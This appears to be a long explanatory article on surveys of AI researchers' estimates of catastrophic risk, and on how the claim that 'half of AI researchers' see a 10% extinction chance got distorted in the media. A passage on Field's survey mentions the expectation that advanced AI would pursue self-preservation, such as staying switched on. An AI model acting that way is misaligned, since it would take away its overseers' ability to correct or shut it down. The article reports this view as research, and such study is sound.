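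Some respondents may have had a consistent reason for their answers. A person who expects machines to take over and treat humans well might count that as "disempowerment" but put it under "on balance bad", or even "on balance good". The two people who both expected AI to take control but gave p(doom) figures of 90% and 5% disagreed in the same way. People may also assign less to the worst outcome when they have to divide 100% among five options than when they estimate a single probability. Grace and colleagues take the similar medians as a sign that most of what people meant by "extremely bad" was extinction or something close to it, though the means give less support to that reading.

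### The hopeful answers

In the same survey, 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. On average, respondents gave a 52% probability to the two good outcomes combined and 27% to the two bad ones. The median probability for "extremely good" was 10%, down from 20% in 2016, and the median for "extremely bad" was 5%.

Nearly two thirds of all respondents put some probability on both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one. A researcher can expect AI to be a great benefit and also think there is a one in ten chance that it ends in disaster.

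The researchers also gave mixed answers about what to do. Seventy per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But when AI Impacts asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace than the current one, 38% a faster pace and 27% no change. Fifty-five per cent thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. A fair summary of these researchers' views on the danger would include both that figure and the 10%.

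### Results from 2022 and 2023

These figures describe what researchers thought in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. AI has advanced a great deal since, and opinions may have moved in either direction.

AI Impacts collected answers for a fourth round in 2024 but seems not to have published the results by early December 2026. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for something more recent in the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. Her explanation of the survey's methods, which she wrote after the journal had published the 2023 results, still lists the 2024 results as "coming soon".

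Researchers still compare new results with the 2023 survey. When attendees at a public event at Harvard were asked an adapted version of its broad extinction question, their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with the 5% from 2023, and attributes the difference partly to the kind of people who choose to attend such an event and partly to the years in between.

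Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, well above the 35% who preferred a slower pace in 2023. A change in the question or in the people answering could account for some of the difference, and neither figure measures how likely researchers think a catastrophe is.

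## How did one survey question become "half of AI researchers"?

The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction became famous in the spring of 2023, about seven months after AI Impacts published the survey behind it. Within seven weeks, the claim spread from a private talk in San Francisco to *The New York Times* and *TIME*. Nearly everyone who repeated it changed the wording slightly. AI Impacts put its questions and results online, so anyone can compare each version with the original.

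### The original result

When Grace announced the results on 4 August 2022, she summed up the answers to the two questions about extinction as "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%". The 10% was the median answer from the 162 people asked about losing control of AI, and the 5% was the median answer from the 149 asked about AI in general.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports three findings that someone could shorten to "half". In the summary near the top of the results page, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. Further down, AI Impacts notes that at least half of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance. The third finding, lower on the page, is a median of 10% for losing control of AI, which means that at least half of those who answered that question gave 10% or more. A reader who skimmed the page could easily take these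 for a single finding.

By late May 2023 AI Impacts had listed ten notable citations of the survey, five of them in *The New York Times*. It had also begun to correct misreadings. In a post on 8 March 2023, it explained that "median 5%" on the question about "extremely bad" outcomes does not mean that 5% of researchers expect a disaster, and added that "nearly half of people are at ten percent or more" on the same question.

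### "The AI Dilemma"

The next day, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave the talk that made the claim popular. They had founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit best known for its warnings about social media. According to the video's description, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *The A.I. Dilemma*, they were speaking to a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco. They also presented their slides, including the claim, to the heads of institutions and major media organizations in New York and Washington.

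Harris told the audience that "50% of AI researchers believe there's a 10% or greater chance" of humans going extinct "from our inability to control AI". According to the transcript published by The Singju Post, he called this "a stat that took me by surprise", immediately repeated it, and then compared AI to a plane that half its engineers think might crash. In the Center for Humane Technology's transcript of *The AI Dilemma*, the claim also appears in the opening lines, before Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduces the speakers, so the full video includes it three times.

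This version is closer to the survey than many later ones, because Harris kept the loss of control as the cause. But he described the people who answered one question as "AI researchers" in general, and he left out disempowerment, which the question counted along with extinction. A respondent who saw a 2% chance that AI kills everyone and a 10% chance that people survive under permanent machine rule would have answered 12% to AI Impacts' question. Harris would count that person among those who see at least a 10% chance of extinction.

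Harris also used the question with the higher median. Fewer than half of the people who answered the broader question that year gave 10% or more.

On 24 March the Center for Humane Technology released the talk as a podcast episode, *The AI Dilemma* (2023). The episode's page lists the claim first among its "major takeaways", in almost the same words.

NBC's evening news broadcast a more careful version the same month. According to *Video Link*, a transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum, the anchor Lester Holt said Raskin had pointed to a survey in which "nearly half" of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI could eventually lead to "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This is the 48% finding, from a question that 559 people answered. Holt left out the question's assumption that machines will one day do every task better than people, but otherwise reported it well.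 In the same interview, Raskin rounded "nearly half" up to 50% for the plane comparison.

### "Over 700 top academics"

Also on 24 March, *The New York Times* published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay by Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) wrote that "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had taken part in a 2022 survey. "Half of those surveyed" had, they wrote, said that future AI systems were at least 10% likely to cause human extinction "(or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment)".

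They put disempowerment back in, and "those surveyed" is more accurate than "AI researchers". But the rest of the passage combines three results. "Over 700" refers to the 738 people who answered any part of the survey, while "half" comes from the 162 who answered the question about losing control of AI. The passage then describes the danger without mentioning control, which matches a broader question answered by 149 other people, whose median answer was 5%.

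The larger number makes the result look more precise than it was. The margin of error is less than 4 percentage points for 700 people but about 8 for 162. The phrase "leading artificial intelligence companies" is also misleading, because AI Impacts invited people who had published at either of two conferences, regardless of where they worked. Calling them the researchers behind the companies makes them sound more like the engineers who built the plane in the essay's opening.

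Harris may have known about the small sample before the essay came out. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) describes an interview in which the technology reporter Kara Swisher told him that the statistic came from a single question with "around 150 responses". He answered, "Don't trust one survey." The article dates the *Times* essay to weeks after this exchange. The order is uncertain, though, because the article also dates Harris's talk to a month after an open letter published in March, which would put the talk after the essay.

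The "700" figure soon spread to other countries. On 17 April the South African technology site Stuff (2023) described a survey of "700 AI academics and researchers" and quoted the sentence about half of them. Readers would naturally have assumed that about 350 people had given that answer, but about 81 had.

### Tegmark and the headlines

Other versions left out more. BroBible, a website for young men, summarized Harris and Raskin's talk in April under the headline *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*. The article quotes Harris's sentence in full, but the headline omits the 10% figure, which makes it hard to tell what half of researchers believe. If "could" means any chance at all, "half" is too low, because three quarters of respondents in 2022 gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability above zero. Many readers probably took the headline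 to mean that half of researchers think extinction is a serious prospect, or even a likely one.

The version with the fewest qualifications came from Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, published in *TIME* on 25 April, Tegmark (2023) wrote that half of AI researchers gave AI "at least 10% chance of causing human extinction". He left out disempowerment, the loss of control and the number of people who had answered.

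Later in the article, Tegmark repeated the figure but wrote that "half of all AI researchers" give "it" the 10% chance of causing extinction. From the rest of the sentence, "it" seems to mean superintelligence. The survey's extinction questions did not assume that anyone would build a superintelligence, so this version turns an overall probability into a conditional one.

Futurism and other outlets quoted Tegmark's first sentence. Best's "number laundering" usually makes the origin of a number harder to find, but here both Tegmark and the *Times* essay linked to AI Impacts' results page. The links may even have made the claim more convincing, because a reader who clicked would have found the 48% near the top and might well have stopped reading there.

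### Mistakes in the rebuttals

In May 2023, the Swedish writer Mathias Sundin published a rebuttal, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. He argued mostly from the low response rate, but he also caught several of the errors described above. He counted 81 out of 162 people who had answered 10% or more, pointed out that 700 people had not answered the question, and criticized Harris, Tegmark and Harari for picking the higher of two results.

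However, Sundin changed the claim while arguing against it, writing in one heading that "Half of AI researchers believe AI will kill us". Nobody in the chain of sources had claimed that, and the difference between giving something a 10% chance and firmly believing it is far bigger than any of the differences he complains about.

Sundin also produced a misleading figure in the reassuring direction. He wrote in his summary that twice as many respondents believed in a good outcome as in a bad one. In the survey, 110 people gave an *extremely* good outcome at least a 50% chance, and 50 people gave an *extremely* bad one at least a 50% chance. About 400 of the 559 people who answered were in neither group. Sundin warns against drawing strong conclusions from the survey, but his summary omits both the 50% threshold and the word "extremely".

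The Daily Beast made a smaller mistake. It reported that only 3% of the people AI Impacts contacted, and 20% of those who replied, had answered the question behind Harris's claim. Those percentages fit the 149 people who answered the broader question. The figures for the question Harris used are 4% and 22%. Like the *Times* essay, the Daily Beast paired the number of people who answered one question with the result of another.

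### Later versions

The larger 2023 survey found that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers Sets The Chances Of AI Causing Human Extinction* reported this correctly, quoting the researchers' own summary unchanged. In 2022, Grace had given journalists "5-10%" for the extinction questions, a figure that needs some explaining, so people who wanted a plain sentence had to write one themselves.

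Some campaigners have become more careful too. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Its companion website, If Anyone Builds It, has a page called *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* that attributes the 48% to respondents instead of to all AI researchers. But the page calls the people surveyed "738 attendees". AI Impacts had invited people who published at the conferences, whether or not they attended, and only 559 of them answered the question that produced the 48%.

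By 2026, some people making the same argument were citing famous individuals instead. In September, Axios cited Hinton's 10 to 20% and Elon Musk's figure of up to 20% to explain why an Anthropic researcher's estimate was nothing new. At an event he held with two Chinese experts, Senator Bernie Sanders asked them whether people like Hinton were exaggerating with their "10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity", according to a transcript in the newsletter Pekingnology. One person's estimate is easier to quote than a survey because nobody has to explain who answered or what they were asked.

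### What kinds of mutation were these?

Most of the changes fit Best's categories, though some could go under more than one.

| Change | Who made it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The people who answered became "AI researchers" | Harris, Tegmark | Generalization |
| Extinction or disempowerment became extinction alone | Harris, Tegmark | Transformation |
| Extinction from losing control of AI became extinction from AI | Harari and colleagues, Tegmark | Transformation |
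| 162 people became "over 700" | Harari and colleagues | Confusion |
| At least a 10% chance became "could" | BroBible | Transformation |
| At least a 10% chance became "will" | Sundin | Transformation |

The most common error was to keep the number and change what it described. None of these errors is compound, because nobody used the figure to calculate another one.

Harris's figure of 50% was a real result, and he named the cause that the question had asked about, so choosing the higher of two medians was not a mutation. It is more like Best's example of the gun debate, in which each side quotes a correct number that helps its case. Quoting only the 50% was accurate, but a fair account would have mentioned that the other question gave a median half as high.

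Leaving out the loss of control matters because AI Impacts had put the broad question to other people, and most of them gave less than 10%. The omission would otherwise be harmless, since the broad question covers that danger too, and people who gave 10% on the narrow question should have given at least 10% on the broad one.

Leaving out disempowerment has no such defence, because the survey did not ask people to separate it from extinction. If people answer consistently, the share who would have given 10% to extinction alone can't be higher than the share who gave 10% to both together, and it may be much lower.

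### Is the claim false?

The 2023 survey was a useful test of the claim, because a result from only 162 people could easily have been a fluke. When Grace and colleagues put the question about losing control to about four times as many people, 51% gave a probability of 10% or more. For the other three questions, the share ranged from 38% to 47% and was highest for the broad question, which is closest to Tegmark's wording.

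"Half" is therefore at the top of the range of actual survey results. It fairly describes the people who answered the question Harris used, slightly exaggerates the result for the question that fits Tegmark's words, and is too high for the other two. The claim also overstates the result by making it about extinction alone and applying it to everyone in the field.

Sundin called the claim a "factoid", which he defines as an invented or assumed statement presented as a fact. That goes too far, because his own count shows that half of the people who answered the question gave 10% or more, and the bigger survey found almost the same share. His headline also denies that half of AI researchers hold this view, but the survey can't show whether they do. The claim is what Best calls a mutant statistic, a distorted version of a sound original.

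### A version short enough to repeat

The researchers have offered two accurate summaries. In the survey's FAQ, AI Impacts writes that the median view among thousands of researchers "puts at least a 5% chance on extinction or similar from advanced AI". This is the safest choice because it holds for every version of the question. But many people don't know what a median is, and AI Impacts had already had to warn readers not to take "median 5%" to mean 5% of researchers.

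The other summary is the range of 38% to 51% in the paper's abstract. It is more complete than any single figure but awkward to say aloud, and a speaker in a hurry will probably quote only the end that suits them.

The broad extinction question from 2023 is a sensible choice for a speech or headline. More people answered it than either of the other two extinction questions, it doesn't specify how the disaster happens, and its 47% falls between the highest and lowest results. A speaker or headline writer could say, "Nearly half the AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or something about as bad."

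That is only seven words longer than Tegmark's sentence. Anyone with room for a few more could add that the median answer was 5%.

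## Do the survey answers show what AI researchers believe?

Several thousand AI researchers have answered AI Impacts' questions about catastrophe. It is hard to know whether the researchers who didn't respond would have given similar answers, or whether someone who typed "5%" had such a definite belief. Critics have raised both points since 2023, along with a popular objection based on a misunderstanding.

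### The 4% response rate

Sundin published his rebuttal of the "half of AI researchers" claim on 9 May 2023. His main argument was that the question behind the claim had a response rate of only 4%. AI Impacts had invited 4,271 people, and 162 of them had answered that question:

162 ÷ 4,271 = 0.038, or about 4%.

The division is correct, but the result isn't a response rate. In all, 738 people replied to the survey, and AI Impacts put the question about losing control of AI to only some of them, chosen at random. Sundin's figure therefore combines two different fractions:

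(738 ÷ 4,271) × (162 ÷ 738) = 17% × 22% = 4%.

Only the 17% measures how willing people were to take part. The 22% mostly reflects how AI Impacts divided its questions among the respondents. Sundin also cites the 22% and calls it low, as if the other 576 respondents had seen the question and refused to answer.

Response rates matter because people choose whether to reply, and those who do may think differently from those who don't. Here the people who answered were selected at random, so the small number of answers makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it up or down.

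Sundin's method also gives strange results when the survey grows. In 2023, 661 people answered the same question, about four times as many as in 2022, but dividing by the 18,459 people contacted gives 3.6%, slightly lower than the 2022 figure. If AI Impacts had written ten versions of the extinction question that year instead of three, the "response rate" for each would have been about 1.4%, even if no more people had refused to answer.

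Few people skipped questions in the 2023 survey. According to AI Impacts' FAQ on its methods, on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The question people skipped most often was about when machines would be able to do an AI researcher's job, and 90% answered it.

The 4% is itself a mutant statistic, of the type Best calls confusion. It began as a correct count of the people who answered one question, but Sundin misunderstood why the count was small. His mistake makes the evidence of concern look weaker than it is, and it convinced some well-informed people. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, for example, recommended the article the next day as "worth reading". The Daily Beast's figure of 3% came from the same kind of calculation.

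Tech Brew (2025) reports that in a University College London (UCL) survey of 4,260 AI researchers, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks. The survey is about 50% larger than AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4% and its own at 15%. A low response rate is therefore at least as much a reason for caution about UCL's more optimistic results as about AI Impacts' more worrying ones.

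### The researchers who did not reply

The response rates that matter are 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. AI Impacts defends them as normal, citing an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. But a survey with a normal response rate can still have non-response bias. If worried researchers were more likely to reply than unworried ones, the survey would exaggerate how worried the field is.

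Nonresponse could bias the survey results substantially. In 2023, 47% of the people who answered the broad extinction question gave a probability of 10% or more, but 85% of those contacted did not reply. Based on the response rate alone, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the nonrespondents would have gone that high, to 92%, if all of them would have.

Neither extreme is plausible, though. If researchers who would give 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be about 31% instead of 47%. For the true share to be 10%, they would have to be about eight times as likely. With a moderate bias, "nearly half" would be wrong, but a large minority of researchers would still be worried.

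The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell fact-checked the "half" claim in 2023 and was unconvinced by the survey. After AI Impacts released its next results, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from several other researchers. The headline is stronger than the article, which reports only that some researchers fear the results were biased. But two people it quotes had declined to take the survey, and their reasons are useful evidence.

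Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that the people who do reply get less email or want to be heard, and so tend to be more junior. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them because he thought many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

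Mitchell's reason has little to do with how likely she thinks extinction is, but Dietterich's comes from his scepticism about it. If many other sceptics did the same as him, the survey would be missing the people most likely to answer 0%.

### Grace's answers

Grace replied to this kind of criticism in the FAQ, which AI Impacts published on 31 October 2025. She first argues that most people could not have known what they were avoiding, because the invitation was vague and extinction first came up on the third page of questions. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Even if all of them would have put the risk below 10%, counting them would lower the 47% only to about 40%.

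In the 2023 survey, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the last page. AI Impacts calculates that if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least worried, the median answer would still have been 5%.

Some researchers might have recognized AI Impacts and guessed what the survey was about. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with several combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (well known for its warnings about AI), and some with no logo. Response rates before the reminders were 8 to 9% whichever logos she used. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation.

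AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied. Grace and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates, with a few exceptions. Women were about two thirds as likely as average to take part, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But only about one in ten of the researchers were women, so this can't have changed the totals much. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate would make respondents look slightly less worried than the field as a whole.

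Grace's best evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The options ranged from "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal". Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", so professional AI safety researchers can't have been a large part of the sample. AI Impacts also found that respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the full sample.

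People who barely remember thinking about AI risk probably did not take a 15-minute survey to warn the world about it. This is a strong argument against the suspicion that worried activists produced the 5% figure.

Removing the enthusiasts from the sample is a weaker answer to the opposite suspicion, that sceptics stayed away, because the sceptics are still missing. Somebody like Dietterich, who has thought about the subject and finds the questions objectionable, would not appear in either group. Grace accepts that a few people avoid the survey because of their opinions, and in 2024 she gave people who declined to take part a link where they could say why. Out of tens of thousands of people, twelve answered, and two of them wanted to prevent effects they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve replies are far too few to estimate how often people avoid the survey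 because of their opinions.

Looking up people's backgrounds doesn't settle whether the survey has non-response bias, since two researchers with the same degree, employer and country can disagree completely about AI. AI Impacts suggests a better test, which is to offer some people much more than $50 to take the survey. If many reluctant researchers then responded and the answers stayed the same, the bias would probably be small. If the new respondents were much less worried, the survey results would need correcting.

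### Funding and the choice of questions

AI Impacts has received money from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on the dangers of AI. Scientific American reports that some researchers think these links influenced the survey questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's work on AI, told the magazine that people in the field were uncomfortable with the focus on extinction, which they believe distracts from other problems.

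Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money goes to respondents, and AI Impacts points out that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce some on purpose.

This answers the charge that AI Impacts skews its results for money, but people who share their funders' worries would ask about them without being paid to. Dietterich objects that when a question asks people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, almost any result can support an alarming conclusion. That objection is fair for the five-outcome question, but the three extinction questions don't include the assumption. AI Impacts also asked half of its respondents about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before mentioning extinction. The funding is a good reason to read the questions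 closely, and AI Impacts has published them all.

### Guesses by people who had hardly thought about it

People who had barely considered the subject gave a median of 5%, which supports Grace on non-response bias but also means that many of the answers must have been quick guesses. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and notes that nobody asks them to justify their numbers. Some may not have had any probability in mind before they took the survey. Sundin compares asking today's researchers about the existential risk from advanced AI to asking the Wright brothers about the dangers of flying in a jumbo jet.

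Grace thinks the answers are worth having, though she does not claim that they are reliable forecasts. People often said that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and she thinks that would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. The survey disproves the claim, whatever the researchers who didn't respond believe, because in 2023 about 1,200 published researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more.

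### Two per cent or one in 30 million

Another objection is that people may say "5%" when they mean something far smaller. The best evidence for this comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside a forecasting tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament.

The institute recruited 912 college graduates online and asked them for percentages. Their median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. The researchers then asked the same people again in a different format. They first showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They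 then asked them to fill in the missing number in "1 in X".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. The researchers had given people only some examples and a different blank to fill in, so no new argument or discovery about AI could explain the drop.

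Both things changed at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The format probably had some effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a guide to presenting numbers, people generally find a risk of "1 in 20" more alarming than a risk of "5%". Someone expressing the same low level of worry would therefore need a smaller probability in the "1 in X" form. But this effect alone seems unlikely to account for a factor of 600,000.

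The examples probably had a larger effect. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes a follow-up in which his team removed the least likely events from the list. Several people then picked the lowest number still on it. Karger isn't sure whether they were bad at judging small probabilities or only meant that the risk was very low.

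If people choose whichever number is at the bottom of the list, "1 in 30 million" is no closer to their real opinion than "2%" was. They may have felt only that extinction was very unlikely, and looked for a number that seemed to fit. On a scale from 0 to 100, that might be 2, but 2% would look very high beside a list of odds with examples about lightning and future presidents.

Karger gives an example of how differently people can use the same percentage. As he recalls, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked on a *New York Times* podcast how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said she was an optimist and then suggested about 15%.

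Grace doubts that the problem is serious in her survey. A researcher whose true estimate was 0.0001% could round it to 0% or 1%, but would have little reason to choose 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and it is hard to believe that all of them meant tiny fractions of 1%. AI Impacts adds that people who had thought a lot about advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher answers than those who had not. If careful thought led people to very low numbers, those who had thought more should have given lower answers.

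Her argument about rounding assumes that people start with an exact probability and then round it. If they start with a vague feeling, 5% is a natural way to write "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Her point about the higher answers is better, because few people would say 50% to mean "almost impossible". A quarter of the respondents in 2022 also gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of zero, so those who wanted to dismiss the danger knew they could answer zero.

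The experiment therefore casts more doubt on the median of 5% than on the finding that many researchers are seriously worried. Grace also notes that she knows of only one experiment with such an extreme result, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more accurate. The guide to presenting numbers gives a reason to doubt the lower answers. It advises against using the "1 in X" form to compare risks because readers have trouble with changing denominators.

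In the 2024 interview, Karger said his team had not yet tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts. AI researchers are used to numbers, so the effect on them might be weaker. But even if it lowered their answers by a factor of only 100, a median of 5% would become 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. AI Impacts could test this by randomly assigning respondents to answer in percentages or as "1 in X", with or without examples. That would also separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples.

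### Extinction or something else

Grace concedes that even a researcher who means exactly 5% may not be thinking of human extinction, because the question also counts disempowerment. In her experience, AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction.

AI Impacts warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead people about both how many would die and what causes the respondents had in mind. A reader might picture machines killing everyone, while a respondent was thinking of a dictator who uses AI to stay in power forever.

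The machine learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the questions did not explain how extinction would happen, what the AI would be able to do, or when. Respondents to such an open question have to account for every route to disaster they can think of. More detail would make their answers easier to compare, but it could also suggest ideas they would not otherwise have had, as may have happened with the question about losing control.

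Specialists don't agree on the meaning either. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another said humans would not be disempowered if their preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if there were no longer humans like those alive today. A third asked how much control most people have over their lives now.

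### Different experts, different answers

Fifty-nine people at the summit allowed the organizers to publish their answers. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. In 2023, AI Impacts asked a very similar question with a 100-year deadline, and the median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. The lowest answer at the summit was 5%, the same as AI Impacts' median.

Part of the difference may come from the two and a half years between the surveys, but who was surveyed probably matters much more. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity has little reason to make a career of preventing it, and is less likely to be invited to the summit. The organizers acknowledge that their respondents were self-selected. One critic complained that the guests didn't represent even the people who work on the problem, because most came from a single school of thought. For similar reasons,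 belief in God is far more common in surveys of philosophers of religion than in surveys of philosophers in general.

The specialists may still be right. They have spent more time on the arguments than most machine learning researchers, and some may have entered the field because the arguments are good. But their 25% is the view of people who work on existential risk, and reporting it as the view of "AI experts" is the kind of generalization Best warns about.

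Surveying different experts might lower the numbers. Margaret Mitchell objects that AI Impacts does not invite authors from the leading AI ethics conferences, many of whom study harms that are already happening. Including them would probably lower the median, although nobody has tested this. Their absence also gives some support to Sundin's complaint that the 2022 sample did not represent AI researchers. Authors from the four venues that AI Impacts added in 2023 gave much the same answers, but those venues also publish mainly technical work.

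For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. About two thirds were academics, and most of the AI safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Despite the title, the results show how far people agreed with nine statements, not their p(doom) figures.

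Of the 111 respondents, about 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, and 42% thought that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about. Campaigners and sceptics could each support their case by quoting only one of these figures.

Field found two clusters of opinion. People in one saw AI as a tool that humans can control, and tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop its own drives, such as self-preservation. Those who saw AI as a tool were less familiar with the ideas of AI safety research, so Field suggests that much of the scepticism may come from not knowing the arguments.

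The evidence for that explanation is weak. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

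Field's abstract also understates how much the experts knew. It reports that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, and others had heard the term without knowing what it meant.

Field also gave each participant a short text to read and then asked about the nine statements again. Some read a warning by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, while a comparison group read a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed in any of the groups. People can learn only a little about AI safety from one short excerpt, but if sceptics were unconvinced mainly because they had not heard the arguments, reading Russell's should have changed a few more minds.

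## Were other survey findings about AI distorted, and in which direction?

Campaigners who quoted the 2022 survey of AI researchers usually cited the figures "half" and "10%". When AI Impacts published its larger survey in January 2024, several news sites cited 5%, the median answer to most of its questions about catastrophe. Three of them misreported that figure, each in a different way, and most of their mistakes made the danger look smaller.

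### What reporters did with 5%

Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that "a majority thought there was a 5% chance" of AI posing an existential threat. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 57.8% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a chance of *at least* 5%, and about two thirds of that majority (38% of all respondents) gave it 10% or more. Leaving out "at least" made the respondents' estimates seem lower than they were.

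Semafor next wrote that nearly 58% of the researchers "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences". The word "could" is ambiguous here, as it is in BroBible's headline, and many readers will think that 58% expect a catastrophe, a figure that is far too high. Semafor also left out the question's assumption that machines will one day do every task better than people.

Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, an article for the science site IFLScience, called 5% the "mean prediction" for extinction or disempowerment. That figure was the median, and the mean was 16.2%, or 14.4% when the question set a 100-year deadline. Felton's figure is therefore about a third of the actual mean.

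A careful reader could have suspected this from the article itself, which also quotes the finding that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave more than 10%. (The researchers should have written "10% or more", and Felton copied their mistake.) If 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, the mean is at least 4.7% even if everyone else gave zero. The mean could therefore be 5% only if almost nobody gave much more than 10%.

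Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* put the chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity" at 5%. Gizmodo overstated the risk by leaving out disempowerment, a less severe outcome that the survey question included. But it also tied the 5% to loss of control. The median answer to the question about loss of control was 10%, so Gizmodo's figure halved that risk.

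Gizmodo's other slips all understate the researchers' concern. About half of the optimists in the survey gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which Gizmodo weakened to "a non-zero possibility". A caption says that "some researchers" gave at least a 10% chance of extinction through loss of control, when 51% of those who answered did.

### A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war

A different survey produced much more frightening headlines in April 2023. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, about controversies in their field. Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed that it is "plausible" that an AI system's decisions could lead this century to a disaster at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

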